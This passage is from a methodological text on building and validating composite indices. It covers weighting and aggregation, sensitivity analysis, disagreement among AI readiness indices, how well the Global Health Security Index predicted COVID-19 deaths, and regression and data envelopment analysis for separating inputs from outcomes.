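| | Resources | Institutions | Safety outcome | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
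| A, after | 100 | 80 | 25 | 68.3 | 58.5 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60.0 | 56.5 |

The geometric mean falls because it depends on proportional changes. A's resources score rose by 11 per cent, but its outcome score fell by 17 per cent. To make up for that loss, A would have needed a resources score of 108, which is above the maximum.

The choice of mean also affects how much a government's score rises when it improves one component. Starting from A's original scores, ten more points on any component add 3.3 to the arithmetic mean. Ten more points add 2.1 to the geometric mean if they are for resources and 6.0 if they are for the outcome. The OECD therefore expects a geometric mean to give countries more reason to work on their weakest areas.

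However, A still leads B on the geometric mean, by 58.5 to 56.5, even after its safety worsens. The formula limits how much high scores can offset a low one but does not prevent it, and A scores high on two of its three components. With A's original scores, B would need an outcome weight of about 37 per cent to take the lead, slightly below the 40 per cent needed with the arithmetic mean.

A geometric mean also makes the whole index zero if any component scores zero, and min-max scaling gives the lowest country on each component a zero. Builders usually avoid this by setting a minimum score above zero, but a minimum of 1 can produce quite different results from a minimum of 10.

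The OECD also describes methods that allow no compensation. In one, which goes back to Condorcet, the analyst compares countries in pairs and, for each component, gives the country that does better a number of votes equal to the component's weight. A beats B on resources and institutions, so A wins by two votes to one. This method also ignores the size of the gap in injuries. A comes first under all three methods because the index has two components for means and only one for the outcome, and changing the formula does not correct that imbalance.

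### Stated weight and actual influence

A component with a weight of one third may account for more or less than a third of the differences between countries' final scores. If every country has the same value for a component, it cannot affect a ranking based on an arithmetic average. For example, the Global Index for AI Safety found that none of its 40 countries had a national strategy on existential risk.

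Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a way to measure influence. Let y be the index score, x_i the score on component i, and V the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The influence of the component is

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

The expression E(y | x_i) stands for the average index score among countries with a given value of the component. An analyst could in principle group countries by that value, find the average index score in each group and calculate the variance of those averages. Dividing this by the variance of all the index scores gives S_i, the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if the component were held constant. Because few countries have exactly the same value, the researchers estimate the averages with a smooth curve. When the relationship between the component and the index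 is a straight line, S_i is their squared correlation.

A component's influence on a score can differ from its weight, and one reason is that some components vary more than others. In the paper's example, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration have 0.11 each (the paper prints 0.016, apparently a slip). Standardising the three components would make their influence equal.

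Standardising the components does not remove the effect of correlation between them. Suppose the three components of the constructed index have equal variances across many countries, and resources and institutions correlate at 0.7 because rich countries tend to have both. If the safety outcome is unrelated to either, its influence on the index is 0.23, compared with 0.66 for each of the others. The figures add up to more than 1 because the correlated components share part of their influence.

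The outcome can have no influence on the score even when its published weight is one third. Countries with large safety budgets and many institutions may also use more AI and have more injuries. If the outcome correlates at −0.5 with both of the other components, a country with a better outcome gains points for it but loses as many, on average, on resources and institutions. Safer countries would then score no higher on average than dangerous ones.

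Paruolo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Sustainable Society Index, which covers 151 countries. Its makers gave equal weights of two sevenths to the components "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World". Sustainable Use of Resources had an influence of about two thirds and Sustainable World less than a tenth, because several of the index's components were negatively correlated. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but all four indicators had an influence of around 0.8. They were so closely correlated that countries ranked much the same on each, so changing the weights would have made little difference.

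Builders can try to choose weights that produce the influence they want, but this is often impossible. The researchers tried this for five indices, and in four of them at least one component would have needed a negative weight, so a country would have lost points for doing well on it.

A component's influence on a score can legitimately differ from its weight. Even when components are uncorrelated and vary equally, influence depends on the square of the weight, so a component with twice the weight has four times the influence. A builder may also want a weight to set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, rather than the component's share of the variation in scores. But if a safety index's harm component has almost no influence on the scores, readers will be wrong to take the ranking as a guide to which countries suffer less harm.

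### Rerunning an index under other choices

Since no set of weights is uniquely correct, the OECD recommends calculating the index many times with different choices and publishing the range of ranks that each country receives. This requires only the component scores and a computer:

1. Set a plausible range for each weight. One way is to ask experts to divide 100 points among the components and to use the spread of their answers.
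2. Draw a set of weights at random from those ranges, making sure that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate every country's score and rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Publish each country's median rank, together with the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of its ranks.

Suppose that each weight in the constructed example can lie anywhere between 20 and 50 per cent, and that all combinations are equally likely. A then ranks above B in about 77 per cent of runs with the arithmetic mean and 66 per cent with the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, A always leads when the outcome's weight is below about 38 per cent, and B always leads when it is above about 42 per cent. Between those values, the order depends on how the other two components share the remaining weight.

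A full analysis would vary the method of rescaling, the formula, the treatment of missing data and the list of indicators as well as the weights. The OECD calls this uncertainty analysis, and uses "sensitivity analysis" for finding which choices cause most of the variation. For A and B, switching to a geometric mean with equal weights leaves the order unchanged, but raising the maximum budget to 500 million dollars reverses it. The builders would therefore need to defend their budget scale more carefully than their choice of mean.

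A real example in the handbook is the Technology Achievement Index, which scores 23 countries on eight indicators. The OECD compared five ways of setting its weights: equal weights, a statistical method based on correlations, two kinds of expert judgement, and a method that gives each country the weights most favourable to it.

| Country | Rank with equal weights | Range over five methods |
|---|---|---|
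| Finland | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Singapore | 8 | 6 to 12 |
| Norway | 12 | 5 to 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 to 23 |

The top and bottom places hardly changed, since Finland did well and Slovenia did badly by every method. An official who reads only that Norway came 12th, in the middle of the list, would not know that other methods could have put it near the top quarter or well into the bottom half.

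The range depends on what the builders count as plausible. Weights between 30 and 36 per cent would keep A ahead of B in every run, and a builder who wanted a stable ranking could choose such a narrow range. Expert opinion is a better basis, but the OECD warns that experts give inconsistent answers when they have to divide points among more than about ten indicators. They may also give extra points to problems they think governments have neglected, instead of judging how much each component matters.

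A stable rank can still be wrong. In this example B is known to have fewer injuries per user than A, but A leads in 77 per cent of runs because those runs give a large share of the weight to budgets and institutions. The 77 per cent is therefore not the probability that A is safer.

### Disagreement among AI readiness indices

Rerunning an index tests the choices its makers considered, but it usually leaves their idea of the subject unchanged. Indices by different organisations differ more than reruns of a single index do. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares five of them: Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the OECD's Going Digital indicators. It calculates the correlation between the published scores of each pair of indices, using the countries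 that both cover.

The average correlation was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index of AI governance and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which concentrates on human rights, lowered it to 0.33. Correlations varied widely between pairs of indices.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
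| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Stanford and Responsible AI | −0.44 |

Levy Yeyati also compared ranks. The United States was always in the top five, but China came first in the AGILE Index and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI. India came 4th in Stanford's ranking and 65th in the IMF's. These gaps are harder to interpret than the correlations because the lists differ in length. Stanford covers only 36 countries, and the IMF covers about five times as many. Estonia ranks 32nd in both Stanford and Tortoise, which is near the bottom of Stanford's list but in the top half of Tortoise's 83 countries.

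The correlations also depend on which countries are covered. If two indices correlate at 0.9 across the whole world, they would correlate at about 0.72 among a group of countries whose scores on one index are half as spread out. A comparison with Stanford's list, which leaves out most poor countries, may therefore understate how closely two indices agree. The editions also date from different years between 2023 and 2025.

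The indices probably disagree mainly because their makers measure different things. Oxford Insights measures whether a government could use AI in public services, Tortoise measures investment and commercial development, and Stanford largely measures research and the AI economy. The Going Digital indicators are not specific to AI. A country can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

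Levy Yeyati objects that the indices give different results even on similar subjects. The innovation and research parts of six indices had an average correlation of only 0.58. But these parts are less similar than their names suggest. Stanford's counts things like papers, patents and notable models, while the IMF's combines research spending with tariffs, bank credit and the free movement of capital. The correlation between those two was 0.02.

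Even so, the disagreement limits how well the indices can measure the same thing. If two measures each correlate at c with the same quantity, their correlation with each other must be at least 2c² − 1. Tortoise and Going Digital correlate at 0.05, so they cannot both have a correlation above about 0.72 with any single thing called "AI readiness". For Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the limit is 0.53. It is therefore a mistake for a minister to treat the indices as interchangeable.

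Disagreement between indices does not show that any of them is invalid. An index of commercial development and an index of human rights can rank countries in nearly opposite orders and each still be valid for its own purpose. To find out whether an index is valid, an analyst has to compare it with evidence about what it is meant to measure.

The 0.93 correlation between Oxford Insights and the IMF also does not show that either index measures readiness well, because two indices that share data and follow national income would agree closely even if neither did. Besides government effectiveness and internet access, both include research spending, mobile phone subscriptions and online public services. Both also tend to give rich countries higher scores. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per head and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean explained 39 per cent of the variation in Oxford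 Insights' scores and 43 per cent in the IMF's, but only 3 per cent in Stanford's.

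## Testing a preparedness index against what happened

No country has suffered an AI catastrophe, so nobody can check whether countries with high scores for AI readiness would cope with one better than others. Public health provides the closest equivalent. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent and respond to epidemics, came out in October 2019, around the time the virus that causes COVID-19 began to spread. Many studies have since compared its scores with deaths in the pandemic. Depending on the countries, dates and data they used, their findings range from a moderate correlation between higher scores and more deaths to a fairly strong correlation between higher scores and fewer deaths.

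### Contents and ranking

The index is a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of health security across 195 countries. Its makers answered 140 questions about each country from public sources and combined the answers into 34 indicators and six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The first five mostly cover means, such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity. The sixth covers background conditions such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.

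The United States ranked first in the index with 83.5 points out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea ranked last with 16.2. The average was 40.2 for all countries and 51.9 for high-income ones. If the ranking predicted outcomes, Americans and Britons would have fared better than people in almost every other country.

### The first tests

In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether countries with higher scores detected their first case sooner and whether they had fewer deaths per million people.

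By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases imported from there. Countries in the index's "most prepared" group took a median of 26 days from 31 December 2019 to find their first case, the middle group took 30, and the two "least prepared" countries took 27. The volume of air travel from affected Chinese cities was a much better guide to detection time, which makes sense because a country cannot detect a virus before it arrives. An estimate of each country's risk of importing the virus explained 63 per cent of the variation in detection time, or 33 per cent with Nepal, an outlier, included.

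The correlation between the index and deaths per million was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation disappeared when Haider and colleagues adjusted for the share of the population aged 65 and over. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher, while an additional point on the index made almost no difference.

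They ran the same tests on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment of countries' health security that the World Health Organization (WHO) oversees. Its scores correlated with the index's at 0.82, which is good convergent evidence, but it predicted deaths no better than the index did.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six other analyses, dated between March and October 2020, that also found that countries with higher scores did worse. The correlations they reported ranged from 0.31 to 0.41.

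Preparing for a pandemic is unlikely to increase deaths. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) examined 85 countries and attributed most of the link between higher scores and worse outcomes to older populations, earlier outbreaks, misclassified deaths and overly simple analysis. In simple correlations, the index's categories were more closely related to the severity of the disease than any other variable they examined, and higher scores went with more severe disease. Once they took other variables into account, age was by far the best predictor and only a small association with the detection category remained.

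### How the result changed with the date

Goldschmidt repeated the test at several dates for the United Kingdom and the larger members of the European Union, 20 countries in all. These countries are close together, have fairly similar age structures and keep reliable records, which removes some of the problems of a worldwide comparison. In July 2020, the correlation between the index and COVID-19 deaths per head was 0.52. By the end of the year there was no correlation. It was −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head.

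The reversal happened because waves of infection reached different countries at different times. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Several early commentators praised Vietnam, which had a modest score and very few cases, but by September 2021 it was recording more than 13,000 cases a day.

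Twenty countries are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.78 for the first result and −0.80 to −0.14 for July 2021. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the change of sign, but the strength of the correlation at either date is very uncertain. The virus also spread between neighbouring countries, so the 20 countries provide less information than 20 independent cases would.

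Studies of US states show the same dependence on timing. The National Health Security Preparedness Index scores states on 129 measures. Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor*, compared these scores with excess deaths between March and August 2020. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year, so counting them does not depend on doctors identifying COVID-19 as the cause. The researchers found no significant relation and concluded that the index did not appear to be a valid predictor, though they noted that this did not prove there was no relation.

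*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) divided the year into three periods. The table gives the difference in excess deaths per 100,000 people associated with one more point on each index, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A point is a large difference, since scores on the larger index ranged only from 5.7 to 7.5.

| Period in 2020 | National Health Security Preparedness Index | Trust for America's Health index |
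|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 30 May | +21.1 (−2.5 to 44.8) | +9.9 (−1.8 to 21.6) |
| 31 May to 3 October | −18.5 (−35.0 to −2.0) | −4.3 (−12.8 to 4.2) |
| 4 October to 26 December | −16.8 (−38.9 to 5.3) | −3.8 (−14.9 to 7.3) |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero. But the relation between each index and deaths changed sign after May, probably because the virus first reached the Northeast and Midwest, where many states had above-average scores. For the larger index, the first two periods add up to 2.6 extra deaths per 100,000, which is close to zero. Keim and Lovallo studied most of the same months, so they may have found no relation partly because two opposite relations cancelled out.

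### Correcting for uncounted deaths and age

Countries with good laboratories and registries tend to score well on the index, and they also record deaths more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. If two countries with these reporting rates each lost 100 people per 100,000, one would report 75 deaths per 100,000 and the other 9. This bias makes well-prepared countries look worse, and it also affects counts of AI incidents.

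Age has a similar effect. The researchers corrected for it with a version of the observed-to-expected ratio, calculating expected deaths from a reference country's death rate for each age group. Suppose the reference rates are 50 deaths per 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 per 100,000 older people. Expected deaths would be 240 per 100,000 in a country where 20 per cent of people are 65 or over, and 88 per 100,000 in one where 4 per cent are. If both countries recorded 160 deaths per 100,000, their ratios would be 0.67 and 1.82.

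The 2024 study reports the result after each correction. The table gives the death rate associated with a 10 per cent higher index score, as a multiple of the rate at the original score, so a value below 1 means fewer deaths. All the figures are adjusted for national income, and the periods end before most countries had vaccines.

| Measure of deaths | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
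| Reported deaths | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.14) | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.22) |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.00) |

Only the last row shows the expected relation. In that row, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 15.7 per cent fewer deaths after 100 days (interval 5.2 to 25.0 per cent) and 10.3 per cent fewer after 300 days (interval 0.0 to 19.5 per cent). The evidence at 300 days is borderline because the interval just reaches zero.

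*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covered a longer period and 183 countries. It used estimates of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the researchers adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that the country with the higher score had the lower death ratio in about 63 of every 100 pairs. The GHS Index website describes this result more generously, as showing that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower mortality than less prepared ones.

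There are two reasons for caution about the corrected results. First, the 2023 result did not hold when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They attribute this to those estimates' heavier reliance on reported COVID-19 deaths. They may be right, but the conclusion then depends on which estimates are better. Second, all excess-death estimates for countries with poor death records come largely from models. If a model fills the gaps using country features that also raise the index score, it will create some of the correlation that the researchers are looking for.

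Researchers also published these corrections after the uncorrected results had made the index look bad, and the 2023 paper has several authors who work at NTI, which owns the index. But epidemiologists routinely adjust for age, and undercounting was a known problem, so the corrections are much more defensible than the raw counts. It would still have been better if someone had committed to them in 2019.

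### Specific preparation or general capacity

Even if the corrected correlation is right, it may have little to do with preparing for pandemics. In the 2023 study, the risk environment category had a correlation of −0.59 with the death ratio, compared with −0.25 for detection. Government effectiveness, a single indicator within risk environment, had a correlation of −0.60 and accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the death ratio, while the whole index accounted for 15 per cent. Indicators closer to what people usually mean by preparedness had much weaker correlations, such as −0.03 for emergency response operations.

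National income also tracked excess deaths as closely as the index did in Goldschmidt's comparison. Its correlation with excess deaths in July 2021 was −0.71 and the index's was −0.69, a difference too small to be meaningful with 20 countries. But income figures were already available, while the index took more than two years to prepare.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries, both together and split into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was not clear in the next three years. Within each group, there was no significant relation in most years. The researchers conclude that the index works better as an indicator of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths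 among similar countries.

Real differences are harder to detect in small groups, so these results do not rule out a modest benefit from preparedness. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues did find a relation after allowing for income, in a sample with many more poor countries. Jang and colleagues could use only countries with complete monthly death records, and most of those countries are relatively rich.

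Income may also explain the index's apparent success before the pandemic. A New Zealand validation study, which PHCC describes, found that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases fell by 4.8 per cent for each ten-point rise in the index. But poor countries score lower and their people die more often of these diseases, so the same result could appear even if laboratories and emergency plans had no effect.

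The index looks slightly better when the outcome is routine childhood vaccination. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, tested whether countries with high scores kept up these vaccinations during the pandemic. Vaccination records are more comparable between countries than COVID-19 deaths, and the study compared each country with its own earlier performance. Between 2015–2019 and 2020–2022, average coverage fell by about 0.4 percentage points in countries that scored 57 or more and by 3.3 points in the rest. Adjusting for income group and region reduced this gap by roughly two thirds, leaving an estimated benefit of 0.91 percentage points (0.41 to 1.41) from a high score.

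### Whether failing to predict counts against an index

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that these indices should be kept despite the early results. Some of their reasons concern the tests. Death counts were incomplete, a total at one date does not show how performance changed, and a country's success also includes keeping schools and businesses open. These objections are sound, and the later studies support the first two.

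Their other reasons would apply even with perfect data. Laboratories and plans are of little use if political leaders ignore them or people do not trust official advice, so capacity may be necessary but not sufficient for a good response. They add that the indices are meant to find gaps for governments and donors to fill, and "were not intended to predict outcomes." This is a serious argument, because an index can be valid for one use and not for another. A health minister can learn from the index that the country has no plan for distributing medicines, whether or not the overall score predicts deaths.

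But the same paper cites the favourable 2023 result as a sign that the index is "a good measure of resilience". If a negative correlation with deaths supports the index, a positive or zero correlation from equally good data must count against it. Stoto and colleagues do not say what result they would accept as a failure.

Their claim that capacity is necessary but not sufficient can still be tested. If it is true, countries with high scores may do badly, but countries with low scores should rarely do well. Suppose that 20 of 50 high scorers have good outcomes, and only 2 of 50 low scorers do. Most of the high scorers have done badly, yet the correlation between having a high score and a good outcome is still 0.43. If 20 of the low scorers had also done well, the correlation would be zero, and the capacities in the index would not be necessary. A correlation near zero in good data would therefore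 be evidence against the claim, unless nearly every country had failed for some other reason. In practice, the test is hard to carry out because the countries with the lowest scores also have the least reliable records of deaths.

The claim that the index can be used to find gaps is easier to test. If a country receives credit for laboratories that can identify a new virus, inspectors can send those laboratories samples and see whether they identify the virus. If countries often lacked the capacities they were credited with, the index would fail at the purpose Stoto and colleagues consider most important, regardless of its correlation with deaths.

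Organizations that publish preparedness indices also make claims that go beyond finding gaps, and these claims need evidence about outcomes. NTI writes on its page that better capability and financing "will save lives". Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) announces a new index for Africa, and its title is a judgement about how countries would cope.

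### A procedure for testing a readiness score

Researchers testing an AI readiness score can avoid most of these problems by making the important decisions before looking at the results. The first decision is which edition to test, and a fair test uses the scores as they stood before the period being studied. The 2019 health index has two versions because its makers changed their method and recalculated the scores in 2021, which lowered the US score from 83.5 to about 76. Several studies also used the 2021 edition to "predict" deaths from 2020 onward, even though the pandemic response could already have affected those scores.

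The analyst should also remove from the score any indicator that measures the outcome being tested. Headley and colleagues recalculated the health index without its vaccination indicator before comparing it with vaccination rates. The Global Index for AI Safety should be recalculated in the same way, since one of its dimensions is the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor. Otherwise, the score could correlate with later incidents in the monitor simply because countries with many reported incidents in one year tend to have many in the next.

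The next step is to publish a plan, before running the test, that names the outcome, the period, the countries and every adjustment. Headley and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0 to 100 and chose the lowest at which they found a protective effect and their method's assumptions held. This is a reasonable way to look for a threshold, but searching many cutoffs makes it more likely that an effect will appear by chance, so the result at 57 points is weaker evidence that the index works. For comparison, an analyst who runs 20 independent tests on a worthless index has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level. The plan would also prevent the analyst from choosing July 2020 or July 2021 after seeing which gave the preferred answer.

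The analyst must specify in the plan how to correct for differences in reporting. Ideally, the outcome data would come from a source that does not depend on a country's capacity to detect harm, such as a survey with the same questions about AI fraud in every country. If the analyst has to use estimates, they should report the result before and after each correction, as in the 2024 study, and repeat the analysis with a second set of estimates.

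The score should then be compared with a simple predictor such as income per head. Goldschmidt's correlations imply that income alone explained about 50 per cent of the variation in excess deaths. How much the index would add depends on its correlation with income, which he does not report. If that correlation were 0.8, the index and income together would explain about 55 per cent of the variation, and if it were 0.5, about 65 per cent. In the first case, a government would gain little from paying for the index as a forecast. For AI harm, the number of users is another obvious predictor to compare with the score.

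Finally, the analyst should say in advance how strong a relationship would make the score useful, and report the uncertainty in the result, especially for AI indices that cover few countries. If the Global Index for AI Safety had a correlation of −0.39 with some well-measured harm across its 40 countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.63 to −0.09, and a government could not tell whether the index was a fairly good predictor or almost useless.

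## Separating inputs from outputs statistically

A composite that adds safety budgets to injury rates cannot show whether the budgets prevented any injuries. Statisticians have several ways to separate inputs from results and compare the two. The simplest requires only two scores for each country, while the most demanding require comparable data on inputs, background conditions and outcomes for dozens of cases. Much of the statistical literature uses "output" for any result, including outcomes such as better health.

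### Two scores side by side

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, publishes the Global Innovation Index, which has separate sub-indices for inputs and outputs. The input score includes institutions, education, research spending and infrastructure. The output score includes patents, scientific articles and high-technology exports. The overall score is the average of the two, but readers can compare them to check whether a country that invests heavily also produces a lot.

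An AI safety index could likewise publish one score for institutions, laws and spending and another for harm. This takes no more data than a single composite, but someone must still sort the components correctly. The reader must also judge whether a country's results are good for its level of spending.

Dividing output by input, as older editions of the Global Innovation Index did, is an easy but flawed way to make that judgement. A constructed example shows the problem.

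| | Input score | Output score | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Country Q | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |

P ranks first, although Q produces nearly three times as much. If P cut its input score to 15 and its output fell to 27, its ratio would rise to 1.8. In AI safety, a company that spent almost nothing on preventing harm could have an excellent ratio because hardly anyone used its model.

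The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the builder moves the zero point of the output scale so that both countries score 15 points lower, the ratios become 0.75 and 0.81, and Q now ranks first. For the same reason, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Ratios make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as dollars or injuries, but most index scores have no true zero.

### Performance as a residual

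Regression can allow for background conditions as well as inputs. The analyst collects data on many countries and fits an equation such as

outcome = a + b × input + c × condition + residual

The residual is the gap between a country's actual outcome and the one the equation predicts. The computer calculates the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Analysts often read a country's residual as its performance.

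In a hypothetical example, the fitted equation predicts 1 injury per million AI users, minus 0.5 for each dollar of safety budget per head, plus 0.8 for each weekly hour the average user spends with AI.

| | Country R | Country S |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget per head | $2 | $1 |
| Weekly hours of use | 10 | 2 |
| Predicted injuries per million users | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Actual injuries per million users | 6.0 | 3.0 |
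| Residual | −2.0 | +0.9 |

R has twice as many injuries per user as S but fewer than predicted, so R performs better by this method. The observed-to-expected ratio is a similar comparison that divides observed injuries by predicted injuries.

However, the residual reflects everything that affects recorded injuries but is missing from the equation. If journalists overlooked a quarter of the injuries in R, the true figure would be 8 and its apparent good performance would disappear. R's users might also be unusually careful, or it might have had a lucky year. If differences in performance account for only a quarter of the residuals' variance, and the rest is unrelated to performance, the residuals correlate with performance at just 0.5. The best estimate of what R achieved is then a quarter of its residual, or 0.5 fewer injuries per million users.

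Residuals from an equation of this type also average zero, so they only show how governments perform relative to one another. If every government protected its citizens badly, some would still have good residuals. Residuals can also leave out real achievements. If rich countries supervise AI better than poor ones, and the analyst includes income as a condition, the equation counts the benefit of better supervision as an effect of income.

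When the equation includes the safety budget, the residual measures R against other countries that spend the same, so R gets no credit for spending two dollars a head. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether R used its money well. A voter who wants to know whether the government protects people would leave the budget out, so that the benefits of spending count in R's favour.

The method also needs more cases than many AI indices have. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 to 20 cases per variable, so 40 countries would be enough for two to four variables.

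### Choosing what to adjust for

A causal diagram helps an analyst decide which variables belong in the equation. Each arrow means "influences". This one concerns a hypothetical group of 20 countries:

national income → safety budget → number of models tested → injuries

national income → AI use → injuries

The analyst wants to know whether larger safety budgets reduce injuries. Income is a confounder because it affects both the budget and, through AI use, the number of injuries. The table gives average injuries per million people.

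| | Large safety budget | Small safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 60 (8 countries) | 80 (2 countries) |
| Poor countries | 10 (2 countries) | 20 (8 countries) |
| All countries | 50 | 32 |

Overall, countries with large budgets have 18 more injuries per million people than those with small budgets. But among rich countries, those with large budgets have 20 fewer, and among poor countries, they have 10 fewer. Adjusting for income means comparing countries within each income group, as epidemiologists did for age in the COVID-19 studies. In this diagram, adjusting for AI use instead would also work, since income affects injuries only through AI use and the budget.

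The number of models tested is different because the budget affects injuries through it. If each extra million dollars pays for two more tests and each test prevents three injuries, a million dollars prevents six injuries. But an analyst who puts both the budget and the number of tests into the equation is comparing countries that spend different amounts but run the same number of tests, so the estimated effect of the budget is zero. The money prevents injuries only by paying for tests, which the equation holds constant.

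An analyst should also avoid adjusting for anything that both the budget and the injuries influence. Governments might hold public inquiries after many injuries, or because a well-funded safety institute asks for one. A study limited to countries with inquiries would include those with small budgets mainly because they had many injuries. Large budgets would then appear to reduce injuries even if they had no effect.

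The data cannot confirm that the diagram is right. Public concern about AI, which few countries measure, might be another confounder because it could increase safety budgets and also make people more careful. Injuries in one year might also increase the next year's budget. The diagram makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can point to a missing arrow.

### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) compares each case with the best of similar cases, rather than with the typical one as regression does. The analyst finds the highest outcome at each level of input. These best cases, and the lines that join them, form the frontier. A case on the frontier scores 1, and cases further below it score lower.

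The next example uses four hypothetical companies. The input is each company's safety spending in millions of dollars, and the outcome is how many of every 100 serious misuse attempts it stops.

| Company | Input | Outcome | Score, constant returns | Score, variable returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L | 20 | 70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| M | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| N | 40 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

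Constant returns means doubling the input should double the outcome. The score is the outcome per million dollars, divided by the highest such figure. K stops 4 attempts per million dollars and L stops 3.5, so L scores 3.5 / 4, or 0.88. M stops 2 and N stops 1.5, so they score 0.50 and 0.38.

That assumption can't hold here, because it implies that a company as efficient as K could spend 40 million dollars and stop 160 out of 100 attempts. If returns are allowed to vary, the frontier runs from K to L to M and becomes flatter as spending rises. The analyst then compares N's 60 with M's 80, the best outcome at N's level of spending, which gives N a score of 60 / 80, or 0.75.

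Assuming variable returns is more realistic here, but three of the four companies then score 1.00. K would score 1.00 even if it stopped only 5 attempts, because no other company spends so little. M would score 1.00 however much it spent, because no company stops more attempts. A score of 1.00 is therefore not proof of good safety work.

DEA can also handle several inputs and outcomes. For each company, it finds the weights that maximize the ratio of weighted outcomes to weighted inputs, provided that no company would score above 1 with the same weights. This avoids a dispute about weights, but a company that excels at preventing fraud could score 1 while neglecting cyberattacks, unless the analyst sets a minimum weight for each outcome.

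Since the best cases define the frontier, an error in one of them can change many scores. If K had really stopped 20 attempts instead of 40, under constant returns L would rise from 0.88 to 1.00 and K would fall from 1.00 to 0.57. M and N would also score higher, although their own data would be the same. Regression spreads the effect of such an error over all the cases, while basic DEA treats every recorded outcome as exact.

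*Measuring World Better Life Frontier* (Mizobuchi, 2013) applies the method to the OECD's Better Life Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on eleven topics, including income, housing, health, safety and life satisfaction, and lets users choose the weights. The paper treats the topics as outputs and a country's wealth as the input, using World Bank estimates of produced capital (such as machinery), natural capital (such as farmland) and intangible capital (such as skills and institutions).

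When each of the 34 countries could choose its own weights and the analysis ignored wealth, 19 of them tied for first place. Including wealth reduced the tie to between 6 and 10 countries, depending on which forms of capital counted. Scores rose with income per head when the analysis ignored wealth, but fell as income rose when all three forms of capital counted. In that version, every country in the poorest income group except Hungary came joint first, as did the United States. Greece, New Zealand and Spain ranked low, even though their wealth was modest.

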